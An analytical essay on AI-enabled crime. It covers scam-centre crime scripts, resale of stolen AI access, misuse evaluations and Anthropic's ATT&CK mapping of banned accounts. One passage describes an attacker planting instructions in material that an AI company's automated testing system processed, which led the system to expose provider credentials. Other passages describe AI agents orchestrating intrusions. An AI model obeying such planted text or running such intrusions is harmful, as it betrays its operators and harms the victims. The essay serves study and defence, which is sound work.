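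Anthropic's report contains a clearer example of AI replacing training. North Korea has long placed IT workers in jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the state. These workers used to need years of specialised education, which probably limited how many the country could deploy. The operators Anthropic investigated seemed unable to do basic programming or write a professional email without Claude, and about 80% of their Claude use was consistent with having a job at the time. Anthropic's reconstructed examples of their questions include how to use Outlook and what a smiley face means.

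The evidence that they depended on the model is stronger than it is for the ransomware seller, because someone who could already do the work would have little reason to ask such questions. But they were part of a state operation. AI let that operation use less skilled staff for work it was already doing, and the technique stayed within the organisation.

### Agent frameworks that anyone can download

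Some AI tools are becoming free and available to everyone, as Metasploit was. PentAGI is one of the free scaffolding programs that Anthropic referred to in its September 2026 report. Such a framework divides an intrusion into tasks, gives them to AI agents and uses the results to decide what to do next, so the person who downloads it doesn't have to build one.

Anthropic documented a financially motivated, Russian-speaking criminal, whom it labels GTG-50020, using an open-source platform meant for testing network security. The platform's agents searched a target's web applications for weaknesses without human supervision, and the actor had configured them to break into live systems when they found one.

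The parallel with Cobalt Strike is close, but GTG-50020 was not a beginner. The actor had already broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies, stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. A novice with the same free software would still need to choose targets, keep a model supplied and recognise a useful result. So although this case is good evidence that published frameworks reach criminals, it is weak evidence that they reach unskilled ones.

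The lag is also hard to measure here. Anthropic disclosed the AI-run espionage campaign in November 2025 and said ten months later that the same way of working had spread, whereas Cobalt Strike took four years. However, Anthropic didn't claim that PentAGI or the later attackers had copied the campaign. Several groups of programmers with access to the same models could have built similar scaffolding independently, in which case the ten months would reflect how fast models improved and how hard Anthropic looked.

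### The trade in stolen and resold access

Offenders need a capable model to run any scaffolding, and a market has grown to get around providers' prices and bans. In September 2026, Anthropic described how this market works. Customers of AI companies accidentally leave API keys in public code, apps and websites, where thieves collect them. Other thieves steal keys or login sessions from people's computers. Brokers buy the stolen credentials and supply resellers, who offer cheap access to AI models and replace each key when its allowance runs out.

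Some offenders steal keys for their own use. One hacktivist relied on stolen keys for a month, and affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

GTG-50020 also moved into this trade. The actor planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would process, which caused the system to expose its credentials, including working keys for several AI providers. The actor then used slight variations of the method that had worked to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. The method was quickly used against many victims, but GTG-50020 may have remained the only offender who knew it.

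GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Some customers may have been ordinary people looking for a bargain. Any offenders among them could have told others what Claude had done for them, when they had been using the other model.

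Resold access makes AI easier to try, or raises its "trialability" in Rogers's terms, but doesn't teach anyone a technique. It reaches people whom a provider would otherwise ban or who live where the provider doesn't sell. The GTG-50021 fraud also shows why this market may grow more slowly than demand would suggest. The distrust that held back criminal chatbots such as WormGPT also applies to resellers who promise a famous model at a low price.

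### Counting people who buy the result

Suppose one person uses a model to write a ransomware kit and sells it to forty others, who each attack five companies. The provider's ban data contain one account, although forty offenders have used the kit against two hundred companies. If the forty had each learned to write ransomware with the model instead, the ban data could contain up to forty accounts for the same harm. A provider that saw the number of accounts fall from forty to one might conclude that the technique was becoming less common, when offenders had only switched from writing ransomware to buying it.

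In Rogers's terms, only the seller has clearly adopted something new, which is AI programming. The buyers adopted a ransomware kit, a type of product that criminals had been buying for years. They may not know that a model wrote it, so they could honestly say that they don't use AI.

The answer is different for the criminal baseline, because what an ordinary offender can do depends partly on what they can afford. Many people can afford $400. The kit would raise the baseline if an ordinary buyer could also find a way into a company and collect a ransom safely. If those steps still require money or contacts, a cheaper kit mostly benefits people who were already well placed to commit the crime. Hughes and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario, the *Stand-Alone Complex*, that takes the service model furthest. In it, someone sells a largely automated criminal gang as a package, which would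 also handle getting into the company and collecting the ransom.

Ransomware that a seller has already delivered keeps working after the AI provider bans the seller's account. But a service that calls a model every time a customer uses it, as a romance-scam bot may do, stops until the operator finds another model or API key. Closing the account behind such a service could cut off hundreds of offenders whom the provider has never identified.

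Resold access makes the number of accounts an unreliable measure of the number of offenders. Many offenders may share one stolen key and appear as a single account belonging to an innocent customer, or one offender may use many stolen keys and appear as many accounts. Investigators can sometimes link accounts through shared internet addresses or similar instructions, but resellers make this harder by mixing the traffic of many customers.

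Criminologists faced a similar problem with stolen cars, because they couldn't count the workshops that disguised them. In *Jockeys and joyriders*, Tremblay, Clermont and Cusson instead used recovered vehicles as a measure of joyriding and short-term use, and unrecovered ones as a measure of professional resale and dismantling. They found that amateur demand for stolen vehicles in Quebec had fallen substantially while professional demand rose, and they didn't need to know how many people had learned which method.

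For AI-made criminal tools, an equivalent would be the price of a kit and the number of sellers. If models have made ransomware much easier to write, more sellers should appear and prices should fall, regardless of who the buyers are or whether they know a model was used. Prices could also fall because buyers lost interest, so an analyst would need some measure of sales as well.

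## Breaking an AI-assisted crime into steps

A claim that AI has changed a crime means little unless it specifies which step changed. Someone who buys a ransomware kit still has to get into a company's network and collect the ransom, and a cheque forger can change one stage of a fraud without changing the others. Criminologists use crime scripts to divide an offence into its steps.

### Scenes, casts and props

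Derek Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), took the idea of breaking a crime into steps from cognitive science. While studying how a computer might understand stories, Schank and Abelson had proposed in 1977 that people know how to behave in a restaurant because they have a mental script: enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat, pay and leave. Cornish thought that experienced offenders rely on similar routines, which is one reason crimes often look simpler and more impulsive than they are.

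A script is a series of scenes, each with its own cast, props and location. The script for a mugging on the underground runs from preparing outside the station to getting away, and its cast includes the victim. In a restaurant script, the diners and waiters all want the meal to go ahead, but an offender works among people who would stop the crime if they could, so experienced offenders learn several ways of carrying out each scene. A script records the order of events and the people involved, whereas ATT&CK sorts intruders' methods by technical goal.

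Cornish illustrated the alternatives with the trade in disguised stolen cars, which has at least five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If a gang knows two ways of doing each, it has 2⁵ = 32 routes to the same result. Cornish drew the scenes as a row of cubes that could turn independently, and called the device a "script permutator". Many of the 32 combinations would fail, and offenders settle on a few that work.

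The main purpose was prevention. An analyst who has set out the scenes can match each preventive measure to the scene where it would work, and consider what offenders would do instead. Cornish also hoped that a standard sequence of scenes, which he called a universal script, would make gaps in the evidence obvious. Police who investigate stolen cars, for example, learn a lot about how thieves disguise them, because that helps to identify a vehicle, but may learn much less about other scenes. AI companies similarly learn more about the parts of a crime that involve typing than about the rest.

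Cornish warned against generalising too early, since a joyrider and a gang that exports cars may steal the same vehicle for different reasons and in different ways. "AI-enabled fraud" is the kind of broad category he distrusted. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, called the method's conceptual foundation "rather unclear" and too narrow for the research that others had built on it. Cornish himself used the word "script" both for the routine in an offender's memory and for an account that a researcher pieces together from several sources. A script made from an AI company's records is of the second kind, and shows little about what the offender has memorised.

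### What online frauds have in common

In a 2023 review for the Australian Institute of Criminology, *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, Leclerc and Morgenthaler compared 19 studies of offences including phishing, romance scams, investment fraud and ransomware. They searched for studies at the end of 2021 and added two later ones, so nearly all the research predates ChatGPT and shows how these frauds worked without it.

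The scripts shared three elements. Offenders had to communicate with the victim, for instance by posing as a bank employee on the phone. They recruited *enablers*, people outside the core group who provided a service. These included programmers, callers, and bank and postal staff who passed on information. Offenders also used *money mules*, people whose bank accounts are used to receive and move the stolen money. Without mules, the money would go straight to the offenders, making them much easier for banks and police to identify.

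A language model can do much of the communicating and some of the enablers' work, such as programming, but it can't intercept a letter at the post office. It can help least with money mules, because the fraud depends on a real person with a real account. A gang could use a model to write advertisements to recruit mules, but the gang would still have to find people willing to lend their accounts.

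Many of the 19 studies covered only a few stages of the offence, so Leclerc and Morgenthaler often couldn't tell who had used a given method, or at what point. They also knew of no script research on laundering through cryptocurrency or gift cards, although both were common by then. Academic research, like AI companies' records, therefore provides less information about what happens after the victim pays.

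### A scam centre, step by step

The fullest public description of AI use in a scam centre is OpenAI's "Date Bait" case, published in February 2026. The ChatGPT accounts involved very likely belonged to people in Cambodia. One user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

The gang targeted young men in Indonesia. A man would see a paid social media ad for an expensive dating service called Klub Romantis, which the gang aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The link led to a flirtatious receptionist, who asked what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There he joined a dating platform with profiles of "available girls" and constant announcements of other clients' winnings. A "mentor" then gave him a series of "missions", each costing more than the last. At the end, the gang invented a large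 fee, which its members called the "kill". One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data error. (OpenAI's report converts this to $12,000, but it was closer to $1,200.) Once the man had paid all he could, they blocked him.

Date Bait reveals little about how such a centre finds and manages its workers, so the first row of the table also draws on two other cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers the network in Poipet, and OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers several gangs, including a centre that was probably in Myanmar. The other rows come mainly from Date Bait.

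AI replaced labour in steps the gang's own staff could have done, and replaced skill in steps that needed an ability the staff may have lacked. It added something new in steps that nobody had done before.

| Step | What the model did | How gangs did it before AI | Effect of AI | What OpenAI could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit and manage workers | Made job advertisements, rotas and records of debts and fines; translated between supervisors and staff | Recruiters, clerks, interpreters | Replaced labour, and skill in translation | The paperwork, but not how the centre treated its workers |
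| Build the false business | Made a logo and pictures; helped with the website and with connecting the chatbot | Ready-made templates, stolen photographs, hired programmers | Replaced skill | The requests for help |
| Attract targets | Wrote the advertisements | Letters, telephone calls, bulk email | Replaced skill in writing, and some labour | The text, but not who saw it |
| Hold the first conversation | Played the receptionist automatically | Staff with stock messages and pictures | Replaced labour; closest to something new | The whole conversation with the bot |
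| Win trust | Wrote and translated romantic messages; invented other clients' winnings | Staff who knew the language | Replaced labour and skill | Whatever staff pasted into ChatGPT or sent through its software |
| Collect growing payments | Wrote messages that put pressure on the victim | The same staff | Replaced labour | The demands, **but not the payments** |
| Make the final demand | Compiled daily reports with the gang's estimate of what each victim could still pay | Supervisors with lists | Replaced labour | The estimates, **but not the payments** |
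| Move and launder the money | Nothing on record | Money mules and launderers | Unknown | **Nothing** |
| Drop the victim and share the proceeds | Nothing on record | Staff | Probably none | Signs that staff had closed the case, **but not who got the money** |

The comparison with earlier practice is partly inference, because OpenAI did not see how this gang worked before it had ChatGPT. But the general form of the crime is well documented. *Tainted Love* (2023), a systematic review of research on romance fraud, dates the crime to the early 2000s, and by 2013 a researcher had described it as a sequence of stages.

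No step in the table is plainly new. The receptionist comes closest, because a program that can hold an open conversation with a stranger differs from one that sends stock replies. But Hughes and colleagues describe a much older trade in which fraudsters used automated videos and images to fake sexual encounters online. One forum user they quote thought AI replacements were easy to spot because a complicated question would expose them.

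Translation is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a gang, probably based in Cambodia, that used AI to produce job offers in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. The offers were of a familiar type, promising high pay for trivial tasks, and a good translator could have written any of them. But few gangs would have had staff who could write in all six languages, so AI may have let this one target people it could not otherwise have defrauded.

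Whether AI replaces labour or skill also affects who benefits. Saving labour mostly helps people who already use a lot of it, such as the managers of a scam centre, while replacing skill can let in newcomers. The Date Bait gang already had separate departments, an advertising budget and some way of collecting money. A beginner who copied only its use of ChatGPT could charm victims but would have no safe way to receive their payments. The case is therefore better evidence that AI helps organised fraud grow than that it makes the least skilled criminals more capable.

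The table also suggests where others could block the fraud. Social media companies can refuse the advertisements, messaging services can close the accounts, banks can look for money mules, and an AI company can ban the users. Each measure forces the gang to find another way to carry out one step. When WhatsApp closed one Cambodian gang's fake investment groups, OpenAI found the operators writing messages that blamed the closures on false reports from a competitor.

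Leclerc and Morgenthaler suggest concentrating on steps that are critical to the crime or that offenders can complete in only one way. Receiving the money is critical, but offenders can do it in more than one way. In February 2026, OpenAI also described a gang that posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to scams. The gang asked victims for cryptocurrency, which avoids the mule's bank account until someone wants to turn the proceeds into cash. It targeted people who had already been scammed, so one crime supplied victims for the next, a kind of link between scripts that Cornish had described.

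### How much labour a model can save

Suppose a scam centre employs 100 people and 40 of them write messages. If AI does 90% of the writing, four people can handle the rest. The centre can then do the same amount of business with 64 people, 36% fewer than before. If it keeps all 100 and can move them freely between jobs, its output can rise to 100/64, or about 1.56 times what it was.

In general, if a task takes a share *s* of all labour and AI removes a fraction *r* of that task, output can rise to

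1 / (1 − *s* × *r*)

times its former level. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it. Further improvement to the same part soon brings little. If the model wrote every message without any human help, the centre's output would rise to only 1.67 times the original, because the other 60 people would have as much to do as before.

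The figure of 1.56 is also a maximum. Suppose the centre's money mules can handle only 20% more than they do now, and the gang can't find more. The gang's income then can't exceed 1.2 times the original, however many messages it sends. It would need about 77 people to reach that level, so AI would still let it cut 23 jobs, but its income would grow by at most 20% instead of 56%.

Fraudsters can also run short of victims. Some fraudsters on the forums Hughes and colleagues studied said that people had become warier of automated messages and that lonely people were turning to chatbots for company. Others recommended offering real human conversation and charging more for it. If enough people stop replying, a gang could send 1.56 times as many messages and earn no more than before.

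Needing fewer workers may also save a scam centre less money than it would save an ordinary firm, if the centre holds its workers through debt and pays them little. OpenAI found that users in the Poipet network kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and that some conversations mentioned detention and escape, though it could not establish the circumstances of any individual.

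The same arithmetic helps explain why Hughes and colleagues found so little disruption from AI coding tools in the forum discussions they read, which ran to July 2026. They argue that coding "was not a rate limiting step for scale and success" because criminals already had plenty of ready-made scripts. If coding took 5% of a gang's labour and AI removed 90% of that, output would rise by less than 5%. They reported that forum members took up Claude for general coding in large numbers from January 2026, and that people commonly complained afterwards that they had finished a project with AI but could not make money from it.

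Hughes and colleagues argue that the real difficulty lies in the "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out. OpenAI reports that the centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places and to manage its accounts, and that the Date Bait gang used it to track performance across its departments. If administration limits a gang's size, these uses could matter more than using it to write love letters. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI agents that handle logistics on open forums before 2026, and mainly minor maintenance tasks after that. But they think that professional fraud operations mostly work elsewhere.

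### Testing the models at each stage

Records of misuse show what offenders asked for. Researchers can also ask AI models questions themselves and score the answers, as Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) did at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. Their scenarios covered romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive to trick employees.

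The researchers wrote three versions of each crime, for an individual without technical skills, an individual with them, and an organised group. Each of the nine resulting scenarios had six stages that resemble a crime script: planning, gathering information about the target, falsifying identities or documents, engaging the victim, avoiding detection, and reaching more victims. Law-enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios for realism. The researchers asked the model two fixed questions at each stage, or twelve per conversation. They worded the questions in two ways, one that stated the criminal purpose openly and one that gave an innocent purpose. Testing 14 models, some with several settings, produced 1,674 conversations and 20,088 answers to score.

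A separate model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from one to six on two scales, after the researchers had compared its marks with those of human experts. *Actionability* measures whether an offender could use the answer directly. A score of one is a refusal, two is generic information, three is a draft that needs more work and four is material ready for use. *Information access* measures what the answer adds to an ordinary web search. A score of two is about what a basic search would find, three is information organised more efficiently than a person could manage by hand, and four is detailed guidance.

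| Scale | Scored 1 or 2 | Scored 3 | Scored 4 or more | Uncensored models scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 88.5% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 22.5% |
| Information access | 67.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 10.7% |

Mai and colleagues concluded that the models gave fraudsters relatively little help unless the user worked hard to get around their safeguards. But they give too little attention to the quarter of answers that scored three, in which the model organised information faster than a person could. Those answers wouldn't teach an offender anything secret, but they would save time, which seems to be the main benefit scam centres get from AI.

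The choice of model affected actionability most. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the safeguards from a freely downloadable model. One of them, a small version of Meta's Llama, scored highest on actionability, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model, scored lowest. Stating an innocent purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. Whether the supposed offender was a novice or an organised group made little difference. Nobody tested whether a real novice could have used the answers as well as a group could.

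The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, states that the most helpful answers came almost entirely from open models with weakened or missing safeguards. The numbers in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. If the researchers tested every model equally in each setting, the two uncensored models gave at most a seventh of all answers. At the rates in the table, they would account for at most about 57% of the ready-to-use answers and 20% of the detailed guidance.

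The study was also limited to text, although many reported frauds involve false images and video, and to simple ways around the safeguards. Experts estimated what a web search would have found, but nobody ran the searches for comparison. Very few answers scored five or six, which required the model to build tools that carry out tasks. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the models, which all date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's 2026 cases, in which Claude ran commands inside victims' networks, show that models have since overcome those limits in at least one kind of crime.

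The tests also measure something different from what the scam centres gained. A worker in Poipet who wanted an affectionate message in another language did not need hard-to-find information. An assistant that refuses every question about how to commit fraud may still translate thousands of harmless-looking messages, so it could score low in these tests and save the centres a lot of labour.

### What one company's records leave out

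OpenAI's main source for Date Bait was what the scammers typed. Their messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm either figure. Some of the numbers came from status reports, in which staff have a reason to make their results look good to a supervisor.

A script can also be wrong when a gang uses several companies' models. Nimmo and colleagues found a Russian propaganda operation using ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, which it apparently meant to make with other models. If a scam centre cloned a voice with another company's product, the call would be missing from OpenAI's records, and an analyst might assume that a person had made it. The blank entry for moving the money is just as ambiguous, since the gang may have used another company's model at that step or no AI at all.

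Combining cases fills some gaps, but the result may not match how any single gang has used AI. The recruitment advertisements come from Poipet, the dormitory lists from Myanmar and the receptionist from Date Bait.

Date Bait is also atypical. OpenAI called the scam's combination of manual prompting and an automated chatbot unusual, and in October 2025 it had reported that most of scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT involved relatively simple tasks such as translation. The receptionist, the most novel step in the script, is therefore probably also one of the least common.

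Leclerc and Morgenthaler recommend reconstructing the same kind of fraud from different sources and updating the script as methods change. They consider interviews with offenders the best source, but also suggest court documents, police reports and victims' statements. For a scam centre, bank records of mule accounts could show where the money went, and former workers could describe which jobs people still did by hand.

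## Mapping banned accounts onto the ATT&CK framework

A crime script works well for one kind of offence at a time, but analysts comparing hundreds of computer intrusions usually classify them with ATT&CK. MITRE (2026) calls it a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations", so its entries describe things attackers have already done.

### How the catalogue is organised

ATT&CK's main matrix, Enterprise, covers attacks on organisations' computers and cloud services. Smaller matrices cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. Each column of the Enterprise matrix is a *tactic*, a goal such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. The cells in a column are *techniques*, the methods attackers use to reach that goal, and many techniques have more specific *sub-techniques*. Phishing (T1566), for example, is a technique under the tactic Initial Access, and one of its sub-techniques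 is sending a malicious link to a chosen person. A technique that serves two goals appears in two columns. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version released in October 2026 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise matrix.

The columns, read from left to right, roughly follow the stages of an intrusion. But Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, warns students that they are not a strict timeline, because attackers skip columns and go back to earlier ones. A list of ATT&CK IDs for a case therefore shows which methods appeared, but not their order.

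MITRE also keeps entries for hacking groups, malicious programs and campaigns, and links each of them to the techniques it used.

### From banned accounts to 13,873 observations

In June 2026, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. The study includes only accounts whose malicious activity the researchers knew in enough detail to classify. They summarized what each user had done, identified the methods in each summary and matched them to entries in version 18 of ATT&CK.

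The mapping produced 13,873 observations, spread over 482 different entries and all 14 tactics in version 18 of ATT&CK. The 482 entries must include sub-techniques, because ATT&CK has only about 300 techniques for organisations and mobile phones combined.

Accounts averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account had 16 techniques. Because these figures are so close, an observation is probably one technique recorded once for one account, however often the user asked about it. If so, a user who requested a single malicious program counts as much toward the malware technique as one who worked on malware every day for six months.

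Guru and colleagues report no test of whether two analysts working from the same summary would choose the same IDs.

### What the accounts used Claude for

| Use of Claude | ATT&CK entry | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection by any method | Defense Evasion (tactic) | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | Malware Development, T1587.001 | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | Obfuscated Files or Information, T1027 | 64.7% |
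| Collecting data from a compromised computer | Data from Local System, T1005 | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | Impair Defenses, T1562 | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | Process Injection, T1055 | 30.3% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | Lateral Movement (tactic) | 6.5% |

Most users wanted help building and hiding tools. Four late-stage tactics (gaining higher privileges, lateral movement through the network, taking data out, and damaging or disrupting systems) made up only 8.7% of all observations. Just 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, and fewer than 12 used it to work with ordinary remote login services.

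These figures show what people asked Claude to help with, which may differ from what they did. An attacker who already has Cobalt Strike can move through a network without a model's help. The gap between 67.3% and 6.5% may mean that fewer attackers get as far as lateral movement, that those who do need less help with it, or that a model is easier to use for writing code in advance than for working inside someone else's network.

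The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Guru and colleagues found what they call a subtle shift towards work inside networks. Use of Claude to find out which accounts exist on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated removal of data rose by 6.2%, while its use for developing tools fell by 12% and for phishing by 8.6%. The researchers do not say whether these are percentage points or relative changes.

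### How the ARiES score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It is the sum of three parts:

- *Threat*, from 0 to 35 points, covers how clear the user's malicious intent was, how skilled they were, whether intelligence about known attackers pointed to them, and what they did to avoid detection.
- *Vulnerability*, also from 0 to 35, covers how far the model could provide the harm the user wanted, and how risky the interface was. The API and Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with an AI agent, score highest because users can automate actions with them.
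- *Impact*, from 0 to 30, covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

Claude grades one important element, technical sophistication, by reading the user's prompts and the tools they had it run. It considers the expertise the work required, the user's apparent skill, whether the tools were custom-made, and how deep the capabilities went. Anthropic's safety classifiers supply part of the Impact score, and human investigators assess the consequences.

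Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program while experimenting. The user has no criminal intent, but Anthropic would still want to know. If this user scored 5 for Threat, 30 for Vulnerability and 25 for Impact, adding would give 60 out of 100, while multiplying the three as fractions of their maximums would give about 10 out of 100.

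Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It measures how concerning a case is, which helps a company decide which accounts to investigate first. It is less suited to measuring uplift, since an account can reach 60 because the user is dangerous or because the model was very helpful.

### Whether skill still matters

If AI lets unskilled people do what only experts could do before, an account's skill grade should only weakly predict the rest of its score. Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade from the total and found that its correlation with the remaining score was 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in that score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques an account used was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

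Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users asked for help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20. It concludes that AI can now do technical work for less sophisticated attackers.

This is suggestive, but the correlation might be low for other reasons. Claude has to judge the user's skill from a conversation in which Claude did much of the work, and errors in those grades would weaken any correlation. The sample also included only accounts with enough malicious activity for analysts to classify. Someone who tried to attack a company, failed and gave up after ten minutes would probably not be in it, and lack of skill matters most for people like that.

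There is also no pre-AI figure for the strength of the link between skill and risk, so we can't show that AI weakened it. Guru and colleagues write that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have suggested a well-resourced group. But ATT&CK's older records list techniques that attackers used against victims, while the 16 are techniques that users discussed with Claude or had it carry out, and asking about a technique is much easier than using it successfully.

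### What the rise in scores says about diffusion

The share of accounts in the study that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic's detection also changed during the year, which could explain part of the rise.

Almost all of the movement was from low to medium. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) describes a slightly earlier version of the data, with 793 accounts, of which less than 1% (at most seven) were rated high or critical.

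The boundary between low and medium also falls near the middle of the distribution, where a small change in scores moves many accounts across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, an increase of about six points in the average would raise the share above the boundary from 33.5% to 56.1%.

Better models could produce an increase that large even if users didn't change. The Vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic released stronger models during the year. If two people made the same request in April 2025 and February 2026, the second might score higher because the newer model gave more useful help. The increase would then come from a common shock that affected all users at once, not from imitation. This would also explain how scores could rise so much while the typical account kept using 16 techniques, mostly the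 same ones.

Guru and colleagues also offer more direct evidence of diffusion. In the second half of the year, they saw more users of low and middling skill using Claude in live operations, which earlier had been done mostly by a smaller group of high-risk attackers. If so, the practice did spread to less skilled people. But they give no numbers for this, and the data may be too thin to provide reliable ones. Dividing the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement into three skill levels and two half-years would leave an average of nine accounts per group, so a couple of extra cases could look like a trend.

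They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they don't give a count for each half-year. The published totals don't reliably show growth either. After supplying eleven months of data to Verizon, Anthropic added a twelfth, and the total rose from 793 accounts to 832. The twelfth month added 39 accounts, against an average of 72 a month until then. Investigators probably had not finished that month's cases, which is a likelier explanation than crime falling by almost half. A Bass curve fitted to such totals would mostly reflect the investigators' workload.

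### Is the link between late stages and risk built in?

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues conclude that dangerous attackers stand out by using AI inside a victim's network, not only to prepare an attack.

The scoring method makes this result likely. Impact points are given for actual or potential consequences, and someone already moving through a company's network is much closer to causing harm than someone writing code at home. Threat points increase with depth of capability, which moving through a network would also demonstrate. Guru and colleagues also describe lateral movement and the theft of stored passwords as carrying "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". They may mean that analysts gave these techniques extra points,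 in which case the finding is largely circular, or only that the accounts using them had high scores.

They did check for one kind of circularity by removing the skill grade. The six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). So the results don't depend much on the skill grade, but this check didn't test the Impact part of the score. Impact is worth up to 30 points, so it could by itself produce the gap of about ten points between the lateral movement group and everyone else.

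One test would be to remove Impact and see whether the gap remains. It would be better to compare the scores with independent evidence, such as whether investigators later found a victim. Without such a test, the finding about lateral movement mainly describes how Anthropic ranks its cases. It can still help in deciding whom to investigate, and Anthropic says it has adjusted its classifiers accordingly.

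### How much the AI contributed

An ATT&CK ID identifies the technique but not how much of the work the AI model did. The same ID could apply to a student who asks how attackers steal stored passwords, a criminal who has Claude write a program to steal them, and a spy whose AI agent steals them from a victim's server. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes Verizon as counting the techniques for which an attacker "researched or used AI assistance", which doesn't separate reading about a technique from carrying it out.

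The number of techniques is therefore a poor measure of uplift. A beginner who asks a little about everything will have a longer list than an expert who has the model do one difficult thing. To estimate uplift, an analyst would also need to record whether the model explained the step, wrote something for it or performed it, and whether the user could have managed without help. The analyst could find the first in the records but would have to judge the second, as with the British ransomware seller.

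Fraud fits ATT&CK even less well, because the tactics in the Enterprise matrix are an intruder's goals inside a computer system, and the "Date Bait" gang never had to break into anything. ATT&CK has entries for producing content and stealing money, but no obvious place for recruiting money mules or for the weeks spent winning a victim's trust, and it would not separate the first small payment from the final demand.

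Guru and colleagues studied only accounts that had broken the rules on cyber activity, so their data probably excludes most romance scammers. Some fraud may still appear under other names. Their tool development category includes scripts that manage accounts automatically and scripts that defeat the checks websites use to recognise a visitor's browser. These would help people who run large numbers of fake accounts, but a reader who sees "malware development" would not think of them.

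By May 2026, MITRE had published a separate catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework. iThome's *MITRE* news page describes it as modelled on ATT&CK and meant to give banks' fraud and security teams a common language. If AI companies used it for their scam cases, analysts could compare those cases without having to fit them into ATT&CK, which was built to describe computer intrusions.

### What Verizon made of the data

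Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual survey of security incidents, used the eleven-month version of Anthropic's data. The median attacker had sought help with 15 techniques, and some had sought help with 40 or 50. In reporting this figure, TechTarget wrote that attackers "used AI across 15 ATT&CK techniques", which makes the median sound like the total. Anthropic's users covered 482 entries between them.

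According to jcmunera, Verizon's analysts then checked how unusual the techniques were by counting the known malicious programs in MITRE's catalogue that already used each one. The median technique was used by 55 programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by one program or none. Verizon concluded that AI is mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". On this view, defenders don't need new kinds of defence yet, but they do need to work faster.

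The method could hardly have detected a completely new technique, because Verizon could count an observation only if it matched an ATT&CK entry, and each entry describes a technique someone has already seen. Verizon would have placed an unfamiliar technique under the closest entry or left it out. The data do show that most people were not using Claude for the rarest techniques in the catalogue.

The result also doesn't show whether criminal techniques are spreading, because a technique that defenders have long known can be new to the person using it. If ordinary offenders were learning to do what experts have done for years, Verizon's analysts would still have found a lot of AI help with well-known techniques. A list of techniques also can't show that attacks have become faster, so the advice about speed must rest on other evidence.

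Verizon warned that its assessment might already be out of date, according to News Times' *AI related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026). The data end in February 2026, so they don't cover Mythos, the Anthropic model announced that April, which raised widespread concern because it can find and exploit software flaws.

### GTG-1002 and the case for new categories

One attacker in Anthropic's data received the maximum score of 100: GTG-1002, the group behind the AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. But it used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

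Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, or how the group linked the steps together. The group's scaffolding connected Claude to standard security-testing tools so that Claude could run them, read the results and decide what to try next. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data. Someone who asked Claude for advice on each of many techniques would look much the same in ATT&CK.

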